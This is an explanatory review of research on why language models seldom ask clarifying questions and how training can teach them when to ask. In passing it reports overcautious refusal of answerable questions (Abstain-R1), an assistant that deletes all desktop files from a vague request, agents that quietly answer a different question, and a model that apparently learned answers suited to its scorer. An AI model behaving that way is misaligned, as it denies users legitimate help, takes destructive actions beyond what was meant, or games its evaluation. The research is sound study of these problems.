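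A long questionnaire can do harm even if it includes the right question, because patients who give up before reaching it get no advice. Suppose that 10% of patients leave at each question, that those who leave stay home, and that people with the emergency are no more likely to leave than others. If the insulin question comes first, the expected loss is about 1.02. If it comes thirteenth, after 12 questions that reveal nothing about the emergency, the expected loss is 3.88, slightly worse than telling everyone at the start to go to hospital.

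Sometimes it is easier for a person to correct a wrong guess than to answer questions beforehand. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing the person's reaction. In tests where corrections were easy, the system often calculated that a question would add nothing. On household tasks where it could not count on corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

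Correcting a wrong guess afterwards works for the cyclist, but the vomiting patient who follows the wrong advice and goes to sleep may not be able to write back.

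## Why models answer instead of asking

In practice, models rarely ask questions, even when the answers would be worth having.

### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots tried to clarify what the user meant in 2% of their turns, while users asked the chatbots for clarification in 6% of theirs. The paper concludes that models clarify a third as often as humans. But in the conversations it studied where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

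The larger difference was in follow-up questions, which ask for more information rather than clarify what someone meant. Users asked almost 16 times as many of these as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Instead of asking, the chatbots gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the sets of conversations, which may explain some of the contrast.

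Researchers cannot tell from logs what a user left out, so Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the VagueBench test by removing parts of complete requests. They collected over 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that contained enough information to break into parts. Language models then listed the aims and details in each request, which averaged 1.4 aims and 4.6 details.

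Each request has two vague versions. Both hide the aim, and the second also hides most of the details. For example, one complete request is to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first version changes "summarise" to "work on" and keeps the rest. The second version is "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the original information and the second keeps 19%.

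A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a hidden detail only when the model asks about it. In one case, the user wants a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room, but writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food". If the model asks about something the complete request doesn't cover, the user says they have no particular preference.

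The table shows how often seven models asked a question before answering, using 250 requests in each version.

| Model | Asked when the aim was hidden (%) | Asked when the aim and most details were hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

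Size made little difference. GPT-oss-120B asked about nine of the 250 vaguest requests, and the two smallest models asked about three and four.

Not every answer in this test is a mistake. Most people could guess that someone who wants five bullet points about an article wants a summary, so hiding the aim often leaves the best answer unchanged. Zhang, Bao and colleagues had two graduate students check 100 of the vague requests, and both thought at least 96% of each kind warranted a question. However, the students saw the complete request next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. The test also classifies each first reply as either asking or answering, which doesn't suit replies that do both, as most did in the medical cases that Hua and colleagues studied. The results for the vaguest requests are the most convincing, because nobody could do much with "Help me work on this article"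 without asking what kind of work.

### Newer models and other tasks

The newest models ask somewhat more often, at least when they work as agents. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

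Many of the models' questions were of little use. Of the 609 they asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Models asked for permission much more readily. When a task involved an action the user wanted to review first, they asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm.

Agents that write research reports seldom ask either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three such agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. They based the omissions on logs from three junior researchers, who had reworded 203 of their own questions after seeing an answer, adding missing information to 176 of them. Most often, the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an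 assumption and carried on.

The resulting reports met the researchers' needs less well, but the citations were as accurate as before. A layperson who checked the sources would therefore find nothing wrong with a report that answered a slightly different question.

In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when it reasoned before replying. Agents can ask good questions when they have very little information. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent given an incomplete instruction to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to save the results and what format to use.

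### How ratings could discourage questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that the habit comes from post-training. They present this as speculation. The argument has three premises:

1. The people who rate replies judge one reply at a time, without seeing how the conversation continues.
2. Judged in this way, an answer that looks complete gets a higher rating than a question.
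3. Training a model to produce highly rated replies therefore makes it ask less.

Their example is a question about football, which means different sports to different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the people who ask it mean American football and 40% mean soccer. A model that assumes American football can satisfy at most 60% of them. A model that first asks which sport they mean satisfies nobody with that reply, but it might give 95% of them the right answer once they respond. A rater who sees only the first reply is comparing a usable answer with no answer.

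Zhang, Knox and Choi propose rating the question by where it leads. If k people ask the same thing, the score of a clarifying question is

score = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the answer person i wanted, ŷᵢ is the answer the model gives after person i replies to its question, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the football example, asking scores 0.95 and guessing scores 0.60. If the two scores are equal, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask for no reason.

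In published practice, raters read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply, so it is fair to say that they judge one reply at a time. Companies may do something different with their current models.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found evidence that raters prefer answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated replies, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show how people would rate a well-chosen clarifying question, because the ratings were synthetic rather than human and the count included questions of every kind.

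Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models to ask better questions and compared two ways of choosing which questions to reward. One used a scoring model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies, and the other rewarded questions that led to the right final answer. Rewarding the outcome raised the quality of the final answers by 4 to 6 points more than using the scoring model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which question to ask, though this comparison does not show whether raters would prefer getting an answer over being asked a question.

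The effect of training on such ratings is harder to establish. *Grounding Gaps* took conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, and had models write the supporter's next message. As a small Mistral model was trained on the UltraFeedback preferences, it agreed less and less with the human supporters about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement). But it clarified no less often, in 0.5% of messages before this training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, which could also be due to chance.

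The human supporters clarified in 3% of their messages, so the model was already asking too little before preference training. It had learned to converse by imitating example conversations, and the assistant asked a question in only 12% of them. Shaikh and colleagues also point to an earlier cause in pre-training. Models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because pre-training text contains so many examples of instructions being followed.

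*Abstain-R1* (2026) tested the effect of rewards more directly by training models to decline questions that have no answer and explain what is wrong or missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious, and its accuracy on those questions fell sharply. With the penalty, it answered them again. Rewards can clearly change how readily a model answers. It is unknown how much of commercial models' tendency to answer instead of asking comes from ratings, and how much from imitation and pre-training.

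### Whether models can tell what is missing

A rival explanation is that models don't ask because they can't detect that information is missing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues reject it, partly because larger models asked hardly more than smaller ones. That argument is weak, since larger models might be just as bad at detecting missing information. Their better evidence is an experiment that gave Qwen3.5-27B a prompt encouraging it to ask questions.

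| Request | Asked without the prompt (%) | Asked with the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim hidden | 1.6 | 38.4 |
| Aim and most details hidden | 2.0 | 47.2 |
| Complete | 1.6 | 42.8 |

The model was not trained between the two columns, so it must already have been able to ask questions. Some of its questions were useful, since for the vaguest requests the final answers matched what the user wanted better with the prompt (0.50 out of 1) than without it (0.38). This supports the view that something other than a lack of ability was keeping the model from asking.

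The bottom row shows what the model could not do. It asked about complete requests more often than about those with a hidden aim, and almost as often as about the vaguest ones. Let H be the share of vague requests that the model asks about and F the share of complete requests that it asks about. If half of all requests are vague, the share of decisions it gets right is

accuracy = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

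Averaged over the two kinds of vague request, H rises from 1.8% without the prompt to 42.8% with it, and F rises from 1.6% to 42.8%. Accuracy is therefore 50% in both cases, the same as tossing a coin. The prompt made the model ask over 20 times as often about vague requests without making it any better at choosing when to ask.

*Grounding Gaps* reports an earlier example of the same problem. A prompt raised the share of GPT-3.5's messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, well above the 28% for human supporters. The timing of its follow-ups became somewhat more like theirs, but its few attempts to clarify came at the wrong moments.

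Prompting a model to ask questions may also obscure which gaps it detects, because it may ask needless questions to follow the instruction. Other studies have more directly tested the decision to ask, with mixed results. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Su and Cardie reporting that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. The triage model Jev, described earlier, identified nearly every gap when asked outright, but also reported many that did not exist.

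Shaikh and colleagues found that models do better when a separate model determines when they should ask. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message alone, whether the conversation would run into trouble. They then used such predictions to pick 1,740 messages from the ChatGPT logs, some that called for a question and some that did not. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked nothing in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but asked appropriately in only 2% of the rest. Their overall accuracy was 23%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the small model's predictions determined whether it was told to ask.

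The 54% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had kept only messages that similar predictors got right. On ordinary messages, the predictor was only a little better than chance, and GPT-4o-mini, with no special training for the task, was no better than chance. The first message may not contain enough information to predict trouble reliably.

Zhang, Knox and Choi also found it hard to teach models when to ask. After training on the outcomes of conversations, a Llama 2 model correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right, which may matter more to the user. Newer methods have worked much better. One raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B asked questions to about 90% on vague requests, while keeping it near 5% on complete ones.

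The two explanations are compatible. If training never rewards a well-timed question, it doesn't teach a model when questions are needed, even if the model can write them. Rewarding questions regardless of need would produce a model that asks everyone, like the one with the prompt. A high rate of asking therefore doesn't show success by itself. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about vague requests at similar rates differed substantially in how well they identified when a question was necessary.

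### What developers say they want

Models answer instead of asking despite official policy. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. A later version combines this with stating assumptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the combined rule as a guideline, which users and developers can override. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate.

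Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, generally favours judgement over strict rules. Claude should infer what a user most plausibly wants without assuming too much, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Neither company gives a threshold for when to ask. A model that almost always guesses could therefore be following either policy if its guesses were good enough, but the VagueBench results suggest that they often aren't.

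OpenAI also tests for this behaviour in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it developed with 262 physicians. "Context-seeking" is one of its seven themes, and *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as recognising when key information is missing and seeking the most informative context. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points if the model's reply meets it. A physician can therefore award points for asking about a patient's medicines and deduct them for reassuring the patient too early.

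HealthBench scores a single reply, as ordinary raters do, but its criteria can give a question a higher score than an answer. So rating single replies need not discourage questions if the raters know which questions matter. These ratings don't test whether the patient would have understood the question or whether the model would have used the patient's answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, concluded that models of the time were still unreliable at seeking context, even though average scores had doubled within a year.

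### The case for answering first

A provisional answer saves people from having to answer questions and can help them work out what they want. Someone who asks for Japanese food in Palo Alto might find it easier to reject the expensive places from a list of five restaurants than to name a budget.

Developers have commercial reasons to keep conversations short. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 with a promise of "less back and forth" in its *Model Release Notes*, and introduced a plan that users can correct while the model works. Two months earlier, it had cut the time its models spend thinking because users preferred faster responses. That preference is evidence that people dislike waiting, but it doesn't show that they would dislike one useful question.

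*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points for each question and for asking badly. Llama 4 Scout worked out what the user wanted fairly often but scored poorly because of these deductions, while GPT-4.1 scored well with few questions. Asking did not reliably help the agents in *PersonaCUABench* either. Across runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task.

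When a model answers first, the user has to spot a wrong guess, and correcting it may take several attempts. In the ChatGPT logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, 12% of conversations began with the user trying to fix a misunderstanding, and after one such message, the user's next message was another attempt 30% of the time. Some of those requests were probably just difficult.

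## Training models to gather information before they answer

If training seldom rewards a well-timed question, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. This is difficult because a question helps only later in the conversation. Suppose a model asks the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses. The question gives no advice, and it helps only after the patient mentions diabetes, the model asks about insulin, and the patient goes to hospital.

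A single score at the end of the conversation would reward that question, but it would equally reward any useless ones the model had asked, such as questions about the patient's job and hobbies. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem: working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result.

Models seem to do worse as a task requires more questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what a speaker was referring to. Some learned by imitating good examples (supervised training), and others from rewards for their own attempts (reinforcement learning). When a case needed two questions, the supervised model asked exactly two and then answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 66% and 62% for two reinforcement learning methods. When a case needed three, the figures were 48%, 25% and 20%.

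### Learning from the best of ten conversations

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model generate many conversations and learn from the best ones. They invented 110 people with detailed biographies and paired them with 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Training then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and the person's biography and writes a personalised "gold" reply.
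2. The model in training sees only the request. It asks a simulated user with that biography up to three questions, and does this ten times.
3. For each conversation, the researchers calculate the probability that the original model would write the gold reply after reading it. They keep the conversation with the highest probability.
4. They train the original model to ask the questions in that conversation and then to give a reply based on the answers.
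5. The improved model generates new conversations, and the process repeats.

The third step picks the conversation s that maximises log p₀(g | t, s), where t is the request, g is the gold reply and p₀ is the original model's probability. A question raises this value if its answer makes the gold reply easier to predict, even though the question contains no advice.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies better than the original model's in 72% of comparisons. That share fell to 65% and 62% when weaker models played the user.

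Much of this improvement came from learning to use the answers rather than from asking better questions. When the original model wrote its replies from the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's usual replies only 57% of the time, and the figure fell to 50% after a third round of training.

The choice of reply in the fourth step also matters. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's gold replies, it made up facts about people, because those replies contained biographical details that had never come up in the conversation. Training on the model's own replies avoided both problems.

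STaR-GATE gives credit to whole conversations, so the model also learns to ask any useless questions in the winning conversation. It doesn't learn when to stop asking, because the researchers set the number of questions at random.

### Rating a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained a model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. For each factual question, they compared six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. They scored each clarifying question by the share of simulated users who eventually got the answer they wanted. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better reply in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

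The table shows the results with Llama 3. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the model's answers match the ones people wanted.

| Training | Questions with one answer | Questions with several answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, imitation only | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, rewarded by ratings of single replies | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
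| Always ask, rewarded by probability of the right answer | 43.5 | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| Always ask, rewarded by getting the right answer | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Choose whether to ask | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The reward in the fourth row is much like STaR-GATE's. Rewarding right answers did better by 0.6 to 5.6 points with all three models the researchers trained.

The result in the first column is suspicious. Asking raised the score by almost 12 points, even though a question with only one answer has little to clarify. The simulated user had seen the right answer before replying, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the remaining ones could still have hinted at it. A real user who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints, so the scores probably overstate the benefit of asking.

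They also compared their method with a separate model trained to predict whether a question was ambiguous. With Llama 2, that model's predictions were correct 59.0% of the time, against 53.7% for their method, but using its predictions led to slightly worse final answers. Asking for clarification doesn't always help, even when a question is ambiguous, because the model may be unable to use the reply.

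### Looking several turns ahead

This approach allows only one question and one reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended it to longer conversations. Their reward for a message m is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + future messages)]

The score R is a measure of success at the task plus a rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. The researchers estimate its average by having a simulated user continue the conversation from that point several times. They look only a few turns ahead because running every conversation to its end would take too much computation.

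In one case, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another first asks about the user's preferences. A model that rates the replies for helpfulness scores the code higher because it looks more complete. If the score counts only whether the task has succeeded so far, both replies get zero. If it takes the next two or three turns into account, the question scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to code that works.

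The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best untrained version, which was instructed to ask questions. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of coding tests passed rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. These gains are useful, but the model still failed most of the time.

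The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a new task, answering questions about short stories. One story describes a visit to the zoo with grandparents, and the question is where "they" went when "they" left, which could mean the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents going home. The model asked for clarification on 53% of such ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

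### CollabLLM with real people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

CollabLLM's users rated their documents 8.5 on average, and 56.9% rated the quality as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The researchers report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. People also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the version instructed to ask questions. One user of the instructed version complained that it repeated the same questions "over and over", and a CollabLLM user made a milder version of the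 same complaint.

The study's rules suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants first made notes about what they wanted to write. They were instructed to share these gradually and answer the assistant's questions, and they had to complete at least eight exchanges. Without these rules, someone in a hurry might have pasted in all their notes at once and finished in two exchanges.

The participants were the only people who rated their documents. That is reasonable for a story, since the writer knows best what they wanted. It would be a poor test of medical advice, because a patient can be satisfied with a wrong answer. The study shows that people can enjoy working with a model trained to ask questions, but it doesn't measure how accurate people are when they use one.

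### DialogGRPO, step by step

CollabLLM's simulated user must continue many conversations during training, which takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who built the VagueBench test, instead map out possible conversations in advance. Their method, DialogGRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against one another.

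As an example of the map, the request "Palo Alto Japanese food" has five hidden facts: the aim (a restaurant recommendation), the part of town, the occasion, the budget and the wish for a private room.

1. Each point on the map, or state, is the set of facts the model has obtained so far. The first state contains only the city and the type of food.
2. At each state, a separate model that can see the hidden facts proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each one, and a program records any new facts. A question that reveals something leads to a new state. One that reveals nothing goes no further, but it stays in the comparison.
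3. The program merges states that contain the same facts. Asking about the budget and then the occasion leads to the same place as asking in the opposite order. If five hidden facts come out one at a time, there are 326 possible sequences, including unfinished ones, but only 32 different states.
4. A path ends when the model has all the facts, when another model judges that it has enough for a good answer, or when the conversation reaches a maximum length.

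Every question on the map then gets a score. Let F be how well the final answer would match the complete request, from 0 to 1, let L be the number of questions asked, and let λ be the cost of each question. A path is worth F − λL. The lookahead reward for a question is the average worth of several paths sampled from the state it leads to. The immediate reward is α × min(n, n_max), where n is the number of new facts the question reveals and α sets how much each is worth. The cap, n_max, keeps one question that reveals many facts from dominating. The total is

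R = immediate reward + lookahead reward

A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead reward at that state minus λ, because it uses a turn and leaves the model's information unchanged.

Finally, the method compares the questions available at the same state. A question's advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and its weight in training is exp(A/β), where β controls how strongly training favours the best questions. The table works through one group, using invented rewards and a β of 1.

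| Question | Immediate | Lookahead | Total | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the occasion, and what is your budget? | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.22 | 3.4 |
| Which part of Palo Alto? | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Would you like a private room? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.22 | 0.29 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. Training raises the probability of all three questions in proportion to their weights, and the first gets about 72% of the total weight. With a β of 0.5, the weights would be about 11.6, 1 and 0.09, so the model would learn almost entirely from the first question.

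The comparison gives each question its own credit, but it ignores how far apart the totals are. If the totals were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, the choice of question would hardly matter, yet the weights would be the same as for totals much further apart. The weights are also always positive, so the model still learns a little from the worst question in the group.

### How well DialogGRPO works

Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared four ways of getting Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions: a prompt encouraging it to ask, Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu and colleagues' method, which chooses questions by information gain), supervised training on the best paths from the map, and DialogGRPO. The answer scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the final answer covered what the person wanted without adding unsupported assumptions.

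| Method | Asked, aim hidden (%) | Asked, aim and most details hidden (%) | Asked, complete request (%) | Answer score, aim hidden | Answer score, aim and most details hidden | Answer score, complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Prompt | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
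| Supervised training | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

If half of all requests are vague, DialogGRPO correctly decides whether to ask 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the prompt and 52% for Uncertainty of Thoughts. Supervised training reaches 89%, so most of the improvement came from learning good paths through the map, and the more elaborate weighting added a few points.

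DialogGRPO's score rose by 0.16 even on complete requests, where it seldom asked anything, so better questions cannot explain all the improvement in its answers. Training must have taught the model to write answers that suited the scoring, whether or not it had asked a question. The gain was about the same, 0.15, when only the aim was hidden. It was 0.29 when most details were missing too, which is better evidence that the questions helped.

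The researchers also removed each reward in turn. Without the lookahead reward, the model obtained nearly as many facts per question, but its answer scores on vague requests fell to 0.58 and 0.60, slightly below supervised training. Counting facts is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether they improve the answer. Without the immediate reward, the scores were 0.60 and 0.66, and the model obtained somewhat fewer facts per question.

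Zhang, Bao and colleagues believe the model rarely asks questions about complete requests because its training compares questions within a group, which discourages asking when no question would reveal much. The formula doesn't seem to support this. It subtracts the group's average, so a group of equally useless questions gets the same weights as a group of equally good ones. Supervised training, which has no such comparison, also produced a model that rarely asked about complete requests. Both models probably learned this from examples of answering once they had enough facts.

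The same training worked on a smaller model. With Llama-3.1-8B, DialogGRPO asked questions on 76.6% of requests with a hidden aim and 82.0% of the vaguest ones, while CollabLLM, built on the same model, did so on 3.2% and 4.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DialogGRPO had trained on requests from the same collection as the test. When only the aim was hidden, CollabLLM's answers scored 0.59, close to DialogGRPO's 0.61. The gap was clear only on the vaguest requests, where CollabLLM scored 0.37 and DialogGRPO scored 0.49.

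### Weaker results on unfamiliar tasks

DialogGRPO did less well on two tests that differed from its training data. One of them, MultiWOZ, measures whether a system can complete tasks such as booking a restaurant. Training raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4% to 24.7%, but Gemma3-27B's only from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.9% without this training. To complete a booking, a system has to ask for the right details and then use them correctly.

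AmbigQA, the set of factual questions that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, is closer to what DialogGRPO teaches. After training, Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and Gemma did so on 34.4%. Despite the increase, Qwen still answered about five out of six without asking.

The models also became less selective. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of their questions concerned ambiguous items. According to Zhang, Knox and Choi, more than half of the items in AmbigQA are ambiguous, so a model that asked at random would have done nearly as well. The training seems to have made the models ask more often but taught them little about when a question is needed.

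### Rewarding what the reply adds

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model with separate rewards for deciding to ask and for choosing a useful question. They test this method, CIGAsk, mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company finances. In one example, the user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", a past loss that a company can use to reduce later taxes, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got the same question back reworded and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

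The reward for a useful question compares the same conversation with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The request for more context would receive almost no reward, because the reply added nothing. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the scoring doesn't change as the model learns. When the probabilities came from the model being trained instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous questions the model asked about fell from 87.3% to 23.3%.

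The reward for deciding when to ask uses labels showing which questions are ambiguous. If a question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for answering directly. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets no reward or penalty for choosing to answer directly. A correct final answer earns a further reward.

| Rewards used, in addition to the final answer | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) |
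|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Usefulness of the reply | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The reward for useful replies alone barely made the model ask more, because a model that seldom asks has few questions to learn from. The reward for the decision made it ask far more often, and combining the two gave the best answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Training also works less well when the user is badly simulated. With a small model as the user, the share of ambiguous questions the trained model asked about fell to 46.2%. That simulated user's reply matched the intent it was given in only one of the eight cases checked.

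The method requires a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. Labels are easy to get for a question about a table but much harder to get for a worried person's description of pain. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model grades conversations against a checklist, but someone or something still has to write it.

### Using disagreement between models

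*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids human labels by checking whether models agree. Five models answer the same request, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The uncertainty is the entropy of these groups, using natural logarithms, which is zero if all five models agree and about 0.50 if one disagrees. The threshold is 0.45, so a single dissenting model is enough to suggest asking the user for more information. Another model reads the request and judges whether anything important is missing. When the two signals conflict, a further model decides. They conflicted in 52% of the training examples, much more often than two good measures of the same thing should.

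The system writes three clarifying questions, simulates a reply to each and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement. The researchers then train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 examples made this way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage rewards the model largely for matching the decisions in those examples, whereas CIGAsk rewards each question for its effect on the answer.

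The table shows how often models correctly decided whether to ask. ClariLM is an earlier method that used about 120,000 training examples.

| Test | Requests that need a question (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, original (%) | ClariLM (%) | CLAIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9 | 61.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| IN3 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| CLAMBER | 50.0 | 54.9 | 64.2 | 65.2 |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the data. But a model that always asked a question would score 88.0% on IN3, slightly more than CLAIM, and CLAIM beats a coin toss by only 15 points on CLAMBER. Choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement had a clearer benefit. CLAIM asked about the right missing detail in 55% of ClariLM-test cases, compared with 43% for a version trained only by imitation, without that step.

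Agreement between models can also be falsely reassuring. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, three models all treated the vomiting patient's first message mainly as a case of food poisoning or dehydration. The same misleading frame had influenced all three, so their agreement would have counted as certainty by this measure. CLAIM's separate check for missing information might catch such a case, but measuring disagreement alone would not. Models can also disagree when nothing is missing, such as when some of them get a hard factual question wrong.

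Yang, Zhao and Dou had experts and ordinary users compare CLAIM's replies with those of other models, in sets of 100 pairs. The raters preferred CLAIM's replies more often than not against most of the other models, with more ties against larger ones. They read the replies but did not talk with the model themselves. STaR-GATE, DialogGRPO, CIGAsk and the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi have been tested only with simulated users. CollabLLM is the only one of the six that real people used in conversation, and none of the six studies measured whether laypeople made better decisions afterwards.

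### Asking too much

*LHAW* (2026), a test for agents, distinguishes three ways a model can ask too much: repeating a question, asking for information already in the request, and asking many questions for little improvement. *One More Turn, Less Regret* also measures how often a model keeps asking until the test forces it to answer.

Most of the training methods include some way of discouraging this. Zhang, Knox and Choi let the direct answer win ties, CollabLLM penalises long conversations, DialogGRPO charges for each question, and CIGAsk penalises questions about clear requests. Even so, a low rate of needless questions can still add up when most requests are clear. About 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At that rate, CIGAsk's 87.3% and 26.0% mean that only about 39% of its questions concern an ambiguous request:

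(0.16 × 0.873) / (0.16 × 0.873 + 0.84 × 0.260) ≈ 0.39

When Li and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B, the model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, raising the figure to about 83%. Its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774. The score doesn't account for how annoying needless questions are, so anyone choosing between the models by score alone would pick the one that asks too much.

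CIGAsk's reward for useful replies may partly explain why the model asks needless questions. A reply can make the correct answer more probable even when the request was already clear, and adding this reward raised the rate of asking about clear requests from 16.7% to 26.0%. The reward can reach 0.6, twice the penalty for a needless question, although the method rescales the two before combining them.

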